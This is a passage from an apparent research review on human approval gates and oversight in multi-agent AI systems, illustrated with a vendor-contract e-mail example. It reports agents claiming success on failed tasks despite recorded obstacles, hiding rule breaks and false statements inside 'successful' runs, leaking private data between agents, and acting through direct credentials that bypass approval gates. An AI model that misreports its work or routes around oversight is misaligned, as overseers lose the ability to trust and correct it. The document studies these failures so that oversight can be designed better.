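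The study also gives a weak reason to mix rejections with passes in a reviewer's queue. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study. If it holds, a reviewer who has seen a run of passes will be less alert when an incorrect one arrives.

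### Showing evidence of failure instead of a pass

These reviewers may have had the wrong information. They learn from a pass that the critic found no problems, but not where to look for any. They might do better with evidence chosen to expose failure, such as an untested requirement, a doubtful assumption or a case where the output breaks.

The Python study offers some support. When people had produced evidence that could reveal a defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Most of the misses came earlier, when people failed to think of a useful test. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when totalling a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A critic could supply such a test. However, the people who thought of one themselves were probably also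 better at interpreting the result, so people given a critic's test might not recognise defects as often.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to give reviewers better evidence than Magentic-UI's ordinary record of a run, which lists the agent's actions with screenshots. In an exploratory study, 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

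The researchers then built an interface around the list that linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new people used both versions, and half the answers they judged were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when correctly spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
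| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The researchers don't treat this as a meaningful effect, though the study was too small to rule out a real improvement. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is more worrying, because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

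But this was not a clean test of showing evidence of failure. The interface listed assumptions, which can expose a problem, and also put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A critic's pass has the same weakness when the critic relies on the worker's account.

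Someone also has to choose the evidence, and the critic may look in the wrong place. In the code reviews by Cuadron and Gupta, the reviewers' own tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of cases. When four models wrote tests from the specification alone, 44% to 70% of the test sets failed a correct human solution, so evidence of failure can be a false alarm.

A person can handle a false alarm more easily than an unexplained pass, because the alarm comes with a specific test and the person can check whether the user's request requires what it tests. The reply is therefore convincing as advice about what to put on the screen. No published result yet shows how much following that advice raises the catch rate, so a designer shouldn't use it to justify reviewing fewer passes.

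### The question nobody asked the critic

In the vendor example, the critic can correctly pass the redaction, and the user can correctly confirm that verdict, even though the security approval is still missing. A better critic or a more careful user would reach the same result, because the critic's task did not include checking for that approval.

The screen should show what the verdict leaves out. A program could build the list of requirements from the user's request and the policy worker's record, and then fill in the critic's results:

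| Requirement | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No readable prices | User's request | Passed; the critic searched the text and the file's hidden data |
| Security review before external sharing | Policy worker's record | Not checked by the critic; approval missing |
| Correct version of the contract | User's request | Not checked |

The list must not come from the critic alone, since a critic that has missed a requirement can't report it as unchecked. The program can also miss requirements that the policy worker never recorded, so the user should be able to add to the list.

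Not every line of the verdict needs a person to review it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks checks on a five-level ladder, from a test that a program can decide down to a model's opinion and, last, a person's approval. It warns designers not to treat a model's opinion as a program's test. A program can check whether a security approval exists and stop the run if it doesn't. The critic's reasons and the user's knowledge are most useful for questions of judgement, such as whether the remaining text still lets a reader guess the vendor's prices.

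If the system produces two or three summaries a week, the user can read every passing verdict and the requirements the critic did not check. At a hundred a day, the system could return first rejections automatically and send the user only repeated rejections, disagreements and a random sample of passes. Most passes would then go unread, so this would suit only summaries whose disclosure the company could tolerate. In either case, the verdict should cover only the file the critic examined, not a version the redaction worker corrects afterwards.

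## The case for approving only the finished result

With only a terminal gate, the agents plan, delegate, act and check without stopping, and the user reviews the result once, at the end. The user can do other things during the run, and no agent waits for an answer. The user also never has to deal with mistakes that the agents make and then correct. Pitre and colleagues found that such mistakes were common even in debates that succeeded.

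The finished result is often easier to judge than anything before it. A plan shows only what the summary is expected to contain, and a critic's verdict covers one aspect of it, but the user can read the finished summary and decide whether the partner should have it. Responsibility is also clear, because one person has approved one document. If that person had approved a plan, six handoffs and twenty tool calls, it would be hard to say which approval covered a price left on page two.

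### Pull requests and overnight work

Programmers use this gate every day when they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that wait for a person to merge them. A coding agent makes its change on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so the main version stays the same until the merge. A reviewer who dislikes the change can close the request.

Approving only the finished result lets agents work overnight. In Anthropic's customer stories, the Nuro engineer who checks his code reviews by hand started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. If every step had needed approval, the run would have stopped soon after he went to bed. His team gives such agents tasks with a measurable target, so an agent can check whether a change helped.

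The final gate can also require a second person. If a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the user who asked its coding agent for the change, according to its guide *Review output from Copilot*.

Documents can go through the same process. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a large company where an agent drafts descriptions of how software systems fit together, and a person must approve every draft. Of 13 practitioners who tried it, 11 rejected the idea of using output that no human had reviewed. One warned that reviewers may skip the review because the drafts look so polished.

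When people approve only the finished result, agents don't have to wait during the run, but their work can wait for review at the end. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after its engineers adopted coding agents. The company was merging only slightly more changes than before, so it built an automatic reviewer to approve the low-risk ones.

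Each review can also take more effort. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that the median pull request changing the files that set up servers and networks had 71 lines when a person wrote it and roughly 250 to 300 when an agent did. tianpan.co's *The morning review queue* (2026) points out that a reviewer usually knows why a colleague took on a task and has talked about the approach, but has no such background for a branch that an agent produced overnight.

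Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 16% had a review involving a person. People may have read some changes without leaving a comment, and the unreviewed changes weren't necessarily merged.

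In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of each kind, so the neglect isn't specific to agents' work. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's changes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports the more favourable result that the median project merges almost nothing without review. Both findings can be true if a minority of projects produce most of the unreviewed changes. Projects that do skip reviews seem to choose which changes to review based on risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of bug fixes.

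Even a required approval may no longer involve a person. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

### Keeping everything in draft

A terminal gate is safe only if nothing leaves the system before the review, so all the work has to stay in a draft, a branch or a sandbox until then.

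Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built this condition into a working system. Changes to files go into a temporary copy, and e-mails and other outside actions go into an outbox. At the end the system either makes the changes permanent and releases the outbox, or discards both. The rule for a run T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

The system may finalise a run only if the run satisfies the current constraints (the user's intent, the agent's authority and company policy), its outside effects are still in the outbox, and the system can still undo its file writes and deletions. A person at a terminal gate helps to decide whether the run meets the first condition. The designer has to guarantee the other two, because if either fails before the person reviews the run, rejecting it can't undo the damage.

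Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows that led to a policy violation under ordinary execution. It used an automatic check of the whole run as well as the outbox, so the result doesn't show how well a person would do with the outbox alone.

The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tries out an agent's commands in an isolated container and can roll them back. It switches off the container's network access because a rollback can't recall data that has already been sent.

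Pull requests don't fully meet the condition either. Projects often run automated jobs, such as tests, on a proposed change, and those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, GitHub doesn't run them on Copilot's changes until a person has looked at the code and clicked a button to allow it. The usual model for a terminal gate therefore includes a second gate before the final one. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators can now remove this earlier gate, which gives the agent faster test results but puts the secrets at some risk.

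An outbox suits tasks whose outside actions all come last, but some tasks need one earlier. For example, if the agents have to ask the partner which contract the summary should cover, they must send the question before they can finish.

### How often office workflows wait for a person

The n8n study, *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, gives the best available count outside software development. It examined 6,003 public workflow templates, many for tasks such as answering e-mail and processing documents, and traced what happens between the model's output and any outside action.

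| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A check or branch in the program | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person | 167 | 2.8% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Model's path not traceable | 372 | 6.2% |

The 2.8% figure may overstate how common terminal gates are, because it includes a person anywhere on the path. It may also miss some gates. One template writes replies to incoming Gmail messages and saves them as drafts, so the user decides whether to send each one. The study's method detects nodes that contact outside services, so it may count saving a draft as an outside action with no person before it. The templates are also public examples, and companies may add approvals when they use them.

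In one of the study's examples, a publishing workflow, an agent improves a submitted text and the system asks a person for approval by Slack or email. If the person approves, the system publishes the text. If they reject it, the workflow moves to a separate step, and if they don't respond, the request goes to a manager. The study concludes that designers should treat a model's output as a draft.

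An invoice workflow follows that advice only partly. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, a program turns the image into text, and a model extracts the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then fixes the format, checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. These checks can catch a duplicate or a missing field. But if the model misreads an amount and the result looks normal, the wrong figure can enter the records without anyone seeing it.

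### What a clean result can hide

The Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that reviewers miss many faults in finished work. Other faults don't appear in the result, so even a perfect reviewer who saw only the result would miss them.

A check of only the final output can miss privacy leaks between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a correct appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent. In 41.7% of 4,979 test runs, the final output was clean but private data was exposed in messages between agents or in shared memory. These runs made up about three in five of all those with a leak.

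The models were from the GPT-4o period, and the strict definition of a leak included any private detail that the receiving agent didn't need, even if nobody outside the system could read it. Still, the vendor system could leak details in the same way by copying the full contract into every agent's notes, and the redacted summary would look perfect.

Agents can also get the right result in the wrong way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on a test of airline and shop customer service, which mainly checks whether the agent left the customer's records in the right state. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes had a hidden problem, such as a broken company rule or a false statement to the customer. The exact range is uncertain because GPT-5 did most of the judging, including of its own runs, and the researchers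 found flaws in the test. A redacted summary sent without security approval would be this kind of success.

### Choices the agents never reported

Long runs contain many decisions that the user didn't make. An agent may drop incomplete records from an analysis or change how it measures success, and the finished work may not show it.

AgentMonBench, the test set in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measures how well language models find such choices. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

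- **Missing requirements:** the code contains important behaviour that the instructions leave open.
- **Silent changes:** the code departs from its documentation in five places, yet passes its existing tests. In one case, the program scores an answer by similarity in meaning when it should require an exact match.
- **Real sessions:** the record of a coding session stops just before the user objects to something the agent did. The model has to find the decision that the user was about to question.

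The third part is closest to a morning review. Eight models read the raw records and had to cite one or two pieces of evidence for the decision. Their citations included a correct piece in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. For the three models analysed by length, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the records to 42% on the longest. When a program first grouped each record by what the user asked, what the agent did and what it reported, the range across the eight models rose to 37–61%.

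These models had been told that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, three of them had to determine whether a session contained one. The table gives results with the grouped records.

| Model | Sessions with such a decision that it flagged | Sessions without one that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

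GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, which would give a reviewer little help. The other two missed more than four in ten.

Only models took this test, but they had the whole record of the run, whereas a person at a terminal gate may have only the finished result. The cases from real sessions are also easier in one way, because they include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

### Asking for a fuller final report

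The agents could hand over a report with the result, listing their assumptions, any departures from the plan and the evidence for each claim. The reviewer would then know where to look and would still be interrupted only once.

An agent's own account of a failed run can be very unreliable. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a system with a planner and an executor on 361 desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The system did not fully complete 71 of them. It ended 64 of those runs by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. The executor could have declared failure but never did in about 9,100 calls.

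The system claimed success in 331 runs altogether, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were correct. Since it succeeded in 80.3% of all runs, the claim gave a reviewer almost no information about whether a particular run had succeeded.

The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception. The agent had often recorded trouble during the run that its final claim left out. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. An alarm triggered by signs such as repeated actions and changes of approach caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. These results come from one system built on one model, qwen3.7-plus, and another might report its failures better.

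A report therefore needs a source besides the agent's closing statement. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tried this with Codex on five research tasks adapted from documented failures. Before reporting, the agent had to use a checklist to inspect the code and the run's records. In one task, a score had risen because test data had leaked into training. In another, a connection check had passed only because the program reused an old response. Codex disclosed both problems when it did the review and neither when it didn't. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without it, so the study shows that such a review can work but doesn't measure how often it does.

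Users may most need help noticing serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents go wrong, which include misrepresenting their own actions. The users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice.

The reply is right that the reviewer should get more than the finished result. The surrounding program should list what it can, such as external calls, changed files and unmet conditions, and the agent can add its assumptions and reasons. This would reveal many choices that would otherwise go unreported, but not those the agent didn't recognise as choices. It also wouldn't let the reviewer prevent an action that has already taken effect.

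### Holding back the vendor e-mail

Suppose the redaction worker has an ordinary e-mail tool and sends the summary at 2 a.m. If the user learns from the closing report at 9 a.m. that the security approval was missing, it is too late to stop the e-mail.

Now suppose the tool puts the e-mail in an outbox. At 9 the user sees the recipient, text, attachment and policy finding before anything is sent. The user can discard the e-mail or hold it until the security team approves it. If an agent edits the summary after the user approves it, that approval should lapse, as it does on GitHub when someone adds commits to a pull request.

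The outbox needs one exception. If the policy worker discovers the missing approval at 10 p.m., the request to the security team should go out immediately. If the outbox held it, the partner's deadline might pass before the security team knew anyone was waiting. The designer can make this exception safe by fixing the recipient and wording in advance.

The redaction worker must also have no other way to reach the partner.

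## Whether a gate covers every route to an action

Suppose a person approves every draft that the redaction worker passes to the critic. That worker times out, and the supervisor gives the job to a second worker. The summary then goes out without approval, through no fault of the reviewer, because the second worker's route has no gate.

### Dominance and cuts

A gate dominates an action if every path from the start to the action passes through that gate. This is the standard graph-theory definition, applied to the agent graph.

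Sometimes no single gate can dominate an action, because different branches need different reviewers. Suppose the system sends summaries to outside partners, which requires the security team's approval, and to colleagues, which requires only the user's. Neither gate dominates "send", but together they form a cut, a set of gates where every path from the start to the action passes through at least one.

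An easy test for both properties is to delete the gates from the graph and check whether the action can still be reached. If it can, the remaining path has no person on it. Xavier and colleagues built this test into their checking tool, which reports the unguarded path. They also offer a weaker check for whether the graph has a human node anywhere. Ten of their 18 sample workflows failed even the weaker check, but they wrote the samples themselves and included flaws on purpose, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is.

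The deletion test assumes that a run can take any arrow, so it may report a path that never occurs in practice. In LangGraph workflows, the tool identifies a gate by the word "human" in its name, so it can classify a gate with another name as an ordinary model step. The result no longer holds if the system adds agents or changes its routes during a run.

Even when every path to an action has a gate, a request can go to the wrong reviewer. If the system mistakes the partner's address for a colleague's, the e-mail goes to the user for approval instead of the security team. The designer therefore has to check that every path has a gate and specify which gate each kind of path needs.

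### Two routes to "send"

The vendor system with a retry is a small example. To keep the graph short, this version omits the policy worker, so the critic's pass leads directly to the send call.

- **Normal route:** start → planner → supervisor → first worker → critic → send
- **Retry route:** start → planner → supervisor → first worker → supervisor → second worker → critic → send

The retry happens when the first worker times out before it has a draft to hand over. A gate dominates "send" if both routes to "send" pass through the gate.

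| Gate | On the normal route? | On the retry route? | What the reviewer saw of the second worker's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Yes | Yes | Nothing, only the planned steps |
| Handoff from supervisor to first worker | Yes | Yes | Nothing, only a message to the other worker |
| Handoff from first worker to critic | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Verification | Yes | Yes | The draft and the critic's verdict |
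| Tool call ("send") | Yes | Yes | The e-mail itself |

The gate between the first worker and the critic doesn't cover every route, because the retry bypasses it. The plan gate covers every route, but the user approved "check policy, redact, send" before anyone had written a summary. Reopening the plan gate after a replan wouldn't help, because the retry doesn't change the plan.

The gate on the supervisor's message to the first worker technically passes the dominance test, because a retry happens only after a first attempt has gone through that gate and failed. But the reviewer approved a message that the second worker never received, and the supervisor may have worded the second message differently. Dominance is therefore a minimum requirement, and the reviewer must also have approved what the system is about to use.

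The last two gates meet both requirements, but a later change can more easily create a route around the verification gate. If a developer lets the second worker send e-mail directly so that urgent retries can skip the critic, the graph gains an arrow from that worker to "send". The gate before "send" still covers this route if both workers use the same guarded tool. If each has a separate tool, there are two send actions, and a gate before one does not cover the other.

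This suggests counting outcomes instead of prompts. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that a coding agent might bring about, such as deleting a file outside the project, and identifies which participants each one requires. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, 597 of these were possible, and 279 required the user. The agent could bring about the other 318 alone, though the designers may have intended to allow many of those. In Gemini CLI, another coding agent, the default mode required the user for 473 of 552 possible outcomes and the most permissive mode for seven.

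Chen and colleagues also distinguish two effects of adding an agent. The action may now require the new agent's agreement, or the new agent may be able to perform the action independently. The child agents that Codex started could act independently, with the same authority as their parent. The second worker in the vendor system could also act independently. Adding this kind of agent makes the run more likely to finish, but it also adds a route to the action that a gate has to cover.

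A gate close to the action is therefore more likely to cover every route to it. An early gate can also work, but only if the system carries the decision forward and checks it again before acting. Otherwise, the decision can be lost whenever the system retries, uses a new tool or adds another agent.

### Carrying the decision forward

When an agent delegates work, the limits on that work should go with it. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) have the surrounding program enforce this. An agent that receives delegated work inherits its caller's approval requirements and can't have looser limits. The second worker would then need the same approvals as the first, regardless of the supervisor's message. In their evaluation, the program intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, so some still got through. The system completed 86.9%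 of its tasks.

Inheritance only helps if the agent has to go through the program that enforces it. In computer security, the principle of complete mediation, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) credits to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, requires every access to a protected object to pass through the check that governs it. The agent must also have no other way to act, which depends on isolation and passwords as well as on the drawn graph.

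*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) reports a small test of what happens when agents can bypass an approval gate. When every action had to pass through one approving service, the service issued 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 effects. When agents also had direct credentials, the service still issued 18 commands, but the outside system recorded 26 effects. The service's records looked complete but contained no trace of the eight additional effects.

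Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight actions within about an eighth of a second, but only after they had happened. Salas planted the eight and ran everything on one machine, so the test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. For the vendor system, an approval log is therefore poor evidence that the gate covers every route. The designer needs to compare it with the mail server's log or, better, make sure that no agent has the e-mail password.

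### Checking the approval at the moment of sending

The Guarded Commits design by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines these ideas. Its central part is the adapter, a separate program that holds the only credential for the irreversible action. In the vendor system, agents could ask the adapter to send an e-mail but couldn't send one themselves. A run would go like this:

1. At the start, the system fixes the version of the approval policy and checks that the plan has a suitable gate on every path to "send".
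2. When the run reaches a gate, the system records the decision, the evidence and the exact item approved in a log that nobody can rewrite.
3. An agent asks the adapter to send the e-mail.
4. The adapter compares the request with the record and sends the e-mail only if four conditions hold. Otherwise it blocks the e-mail, and the system returns to checking the plan or obtaining a valid decision.

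The first condition is that the run followed a path in the checked plan, and that this path includes an approval from the right kind of gate. If the user approved the first worker's draft and the run then switched to the second worker, the earlier approval doesn't count. The user's approval also doesn't count if the policy requires the security team's approval for outside partners, so this condition would stop the vendor e-mail. The surrounding program records the path, because an agent's own account of it could be wrong.

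An approval meets the second condition only if it is tied to the policy version and log state that the system fixed at the start. This keeps a single run consistent, but the policy may be out of date by the time the e-mail goes out. If the run pauses on Friday and the company tightens its sharing rules on Saturday, the adapter will still check Monday's e-mail against Friday's policy.

Salas chose the opposite rule. His service compares each request with the current policy and facts, and makes the agent redo any work that depended on something that changed. This wastes some work, but it's the better rule for an e-mail that may have waited all weekend.

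The third condition is that the item must match the one the reviewer approved, which the adapter checks by comparing digital fingerprints. The designer has to ensure the fingerprint covers everything that matters, including the recipient. If it covered only the attachment, a properly redacted summary sent to the wrong partner would pass the check.

*HGC* (Majid, 2026) describes a design for keeping a company's rules in force when it changes agent providers. Under this design, an approval should cover the operation, its inputs, the destination and the account that acts, among other things. A material change to any of these requires a new decision.

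The fourth condition applies only when the system reuses an old decision or lets an automatic rule decide, so it adds no requirement if a person has just approved this particular e-mail. For reuse, the policy and the relevant context must match, and the original reviewer must still be qualified to approve the action. The system must also write a new record that points back to the original decision. An automatic rule must pass the checks that the policy sets for it.

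A bad decision can meet all four conditions. For example, if the policy omits the security review needed for external sharing, the adapter will accept the user's approval and send the summary.

### What the Guarded Commits tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the plan checker on 999 artificial plans they generated. Some were sound, and the others had a planted fault: a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate, or a gate that covered only some of the paths. The checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one.

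That is reassuring about the program, but it was written to find these faults. The plans also had no loops. A real plan with retries has to be unrolled first, with each attempt drawn as a separate stretch of the graph, as in the two routes above. Unrolling requires a limit on the number of attempts.

The researchers then used 271,035 records of human decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. In the 252,386 records that included the item under review, they rebuilt the item and got the same fingerprint every time. This shows that ordinary records contain enough information to reconstruct what a decision was about. The exercise didn't test whether an agent could act without approval, because no agent was acting. The records also had no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers had to invent credentials to test that part.

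The same records show the risk of reusing a decision from one case in another. The researchers simulated a system that reused an earlier case's decision whenever a new case matched the earlier one exactly on certain features.

| Kind of decision | Reviews avoided | All decisions that differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

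For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. The system matched cases on the preceding text and the prompt template but not on the suggestion itself, which may explain much of the disagreement. An automatic rule for short, supposedly low-risk translations added decisions that differed from the person's about 63% of the time.

Disagreement doesn't prove an error, since the person may have been wrong or changed only a word. Still, the vendor system should reuse last month's approval only if the contract, the summary, the partner and the policy are all unchanged. Few cases will meet that standard, so reuse won't save the user much reading.

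Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't compare their design with an approval system in daily use, such as GitHub's rules for protected code. Nobody yet knows whether their design would stop more unapproved actions than the systems companies already have, if those were configured well.

### One approval for one action

An approval may not match what the system later runs. The facts may have changed since the reviewer answered, or the system may apply one approval to two attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, tested a system that ties each approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan and a single execution, so a retry needs a new approval.

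One set of experiments removed protections one at a time to find out what each contributed. The system rejected all 45 attempts to use an approval from a different execution when each approval was tied to a particular execution, and accepted all 45 when it wasn't. The attempts would have produced the correct result, so a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would have found nothing wrong. In a separate test, removing the rule that each approval can be used only once caused a duplicate external effect in all 20 runs.

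Zhang and colleagues also ran 80 cases on task graphs shaped as single chains, branches, merges or a mixture of these. The system rejected changed plans and outdated or repeated approvals, and the information passed to later steps matched what had happened in every case. The disruptions were constructed, with five of each kind per graph shape, but the cases are closer to a multi-agent run than the artificial plans in the Guarded Commits test.

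Their approach also checks the result against the approval. In their example, a person approves marking an invoice as paid, and the database automatically creates a notification that nobody approved. Checking only the request against the approval would miss the notification. Where the database allows it, their system holds the changes back, compares them with what the person approved, and cancels them if they include anything extra.

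The retry in the vendor system can also send the partner the same e-mail twice, even though both copies pass through the gate. Suppose the first worker sends the e-mail, but the confirmation gets lost and the supervisor assumes that the attempt failed. The second worker then proposes the same e-mail as a new action, and the user may well approve it.

Majid proposes that the surrounding program block any action that might repeat the first until it has evidence of what happened, for example from the mail server. The block applies even if the second worker's request has a new identifier. Majid reports no measurements of this design. At the least, the approval screen should tell the user that an earlier attempt may have succeeded.

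### Gates that don't control what happens next

So far we have assumed that the run follows the reviewer's decision. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested that assumption by giving systems the same situation twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and recording what happened in the underlying data. They looked for failures in the model, the software that runs it, and the workflow around both.

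Of 59 public n8n workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after the person rejected it, even though all four had passed a check that a gate was present. Three of them did not check which answer the person had given. One of these sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved".

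The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so four in 59 isn't an estimate for workflows in general. But the cases show a weakness in the definition of dominance, because a gate can lie on every path to an action and still have no influence on it. The designer could catch the faults in the first three workflows by drawing "approve" and "reject" as separate arrows and requiring every path to the action to use the "approve" arrow. The fourth had a wrong value inside a correctly drawn branch, so only running it would reveal the fault.

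In 300 paired cases, 100 for each of three models, no model carried out an action that the person had denied. The models left seven of the 300 approved tasks unfinished. Some of these stops were reasonable, as when a model found a price difference and checked with the person again, but in others the model checked something the person had already approved.

The software around the models lost far more approved work. After a pause, the agent framework CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although it had saved the approvals. The failures came from particular arrangements of parallel and branching steps, which the researchers repeated many times, so 50% is not a general failure rate. Repairing the code that tracks waiting steps fixed all the failures. When a person's answers to two parallel requests arrived together, Google's agent framework carried out only one of the two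 approved actions. It carried out both when the answers arrived separately.

A lost approval can lead to an ungated action, even though the loss itself causes nothing forbidden. If an approved e-mail never goes out, the user will probably ask the system to try again, and a retry is the kind of route most likely to lack a gate.

Deng and colleagues also found that a system can act on an approval after its condition no longer holds. In a banking test with the Agno framework, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then used up part of the money. The system made the transfer anyway in all four such cases with each model.

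A designer can test for most of these faults before using the gate for real work. They can replace the partner's mailbox with a test mailbox, then run the system once with an approval and once with a rejection for each route to "send", including every retry. One e-mail should arrive after the approval and none after the rejection, regardless of what the approval screen shows.

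## How late a mistake can still be repaired

Even a gate that covers every route to an action can come at the wrong time. A useful gate comes after a mistake becomes visible, which may be later than when the agent makes it, so that the reviewer has something to object to. It also comes while someone can still undo the mistake, because after that a reviewer can only learn about the damage.

The vendor system could make several mistakes with different timings:

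| Mistake | When it becomes visible | When it becomes permanent | Earliest useful gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner chooses the wrong partner | In the written plan | When the e-mail leaves | Plan |
| The supervisor calls the missing approval a formality | In the handoff, next to the policy finding | When the e-mail leaves | Handoff |
| The redaction worker leaves a price readable | In the draft | When the e-mail leaves | Verification |
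| A worker saves the draft to a folder the partner can open | In the request to save it, if that shows who has access | When the partner opens the folder | Tool call |

A gate just before the e-mail could catch the first three mistakes if its screen showed enough for the reviewer to spot them. Without an earlier gate, though, other agents would keep building on the mistake, which wastes work and may make the mistake harder to find.

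### How early mistakes begin

In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and its symptom (the wrong final output or the end of the run) was 67% of the run's length. That gap overstates how long the mistakes stayed hidden, since contrary evidence usually appeared sooner. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them.

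In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay when they had people mark the root cause in 1,140 failed runs. The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before it in 28.4% of the runs. Both studies looked only at failures, so they can't show how often agents make an early mistake and recover from it.

### How far a mistake spreads

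Mistakes tend to come in groups. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of the steps after a correct one. In tasks where agents operated a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of this difference may arise because a hard part of a task causes several separate mistakes in a row.

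In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested directly how an early error spreads through a pipeline. Four small models each solved 120 maths problems in four stages, and each stage received only the previous stage's output. With a false step and a wrong answer planted in the first stage, the pipelines kept between 23% and 67% of their normal accuracy.

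When the three later stages could also read the original problem, the pipelines kept 69% to 96%. Most of the improvement came from showing the problem to the stage right after the error. On the main model, that alone raised the share from 37% to 76%, and showing it to the other two stages as well added nothing. With two of the models, adding an inspector agent that couldn't see the original problem didn't change any answers.

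An error in one agent can also do little damage. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced false information into six kinds of agent team that answered questions from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input all the agents shared, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

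The two experiments' results probably differ because of what else the agents could read. In Bu and colleagues' strict pipeline, the later stages had no other source, while most of the agents in Yu and colleagues' one-agent test still had the correct input. A mistake is therefore most likely to spread if it is in something every agent relies on, such as the user's request or the plan, or in something the next agent can't check, such as the supervisor's message about the security approval. An early gate is more useful in those places than on one worker's notes.

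### What a late correction still fixes

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much less a correction helps when it comes late. They removed a piece of information from a task's instructions and gave it to the agent partway through the run. The missing information might be the goal, such as what to deliver, or an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

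| When the agent got the information | Tool tasks, goal | Tool tasks, input | Code repair, goal | Code repair, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
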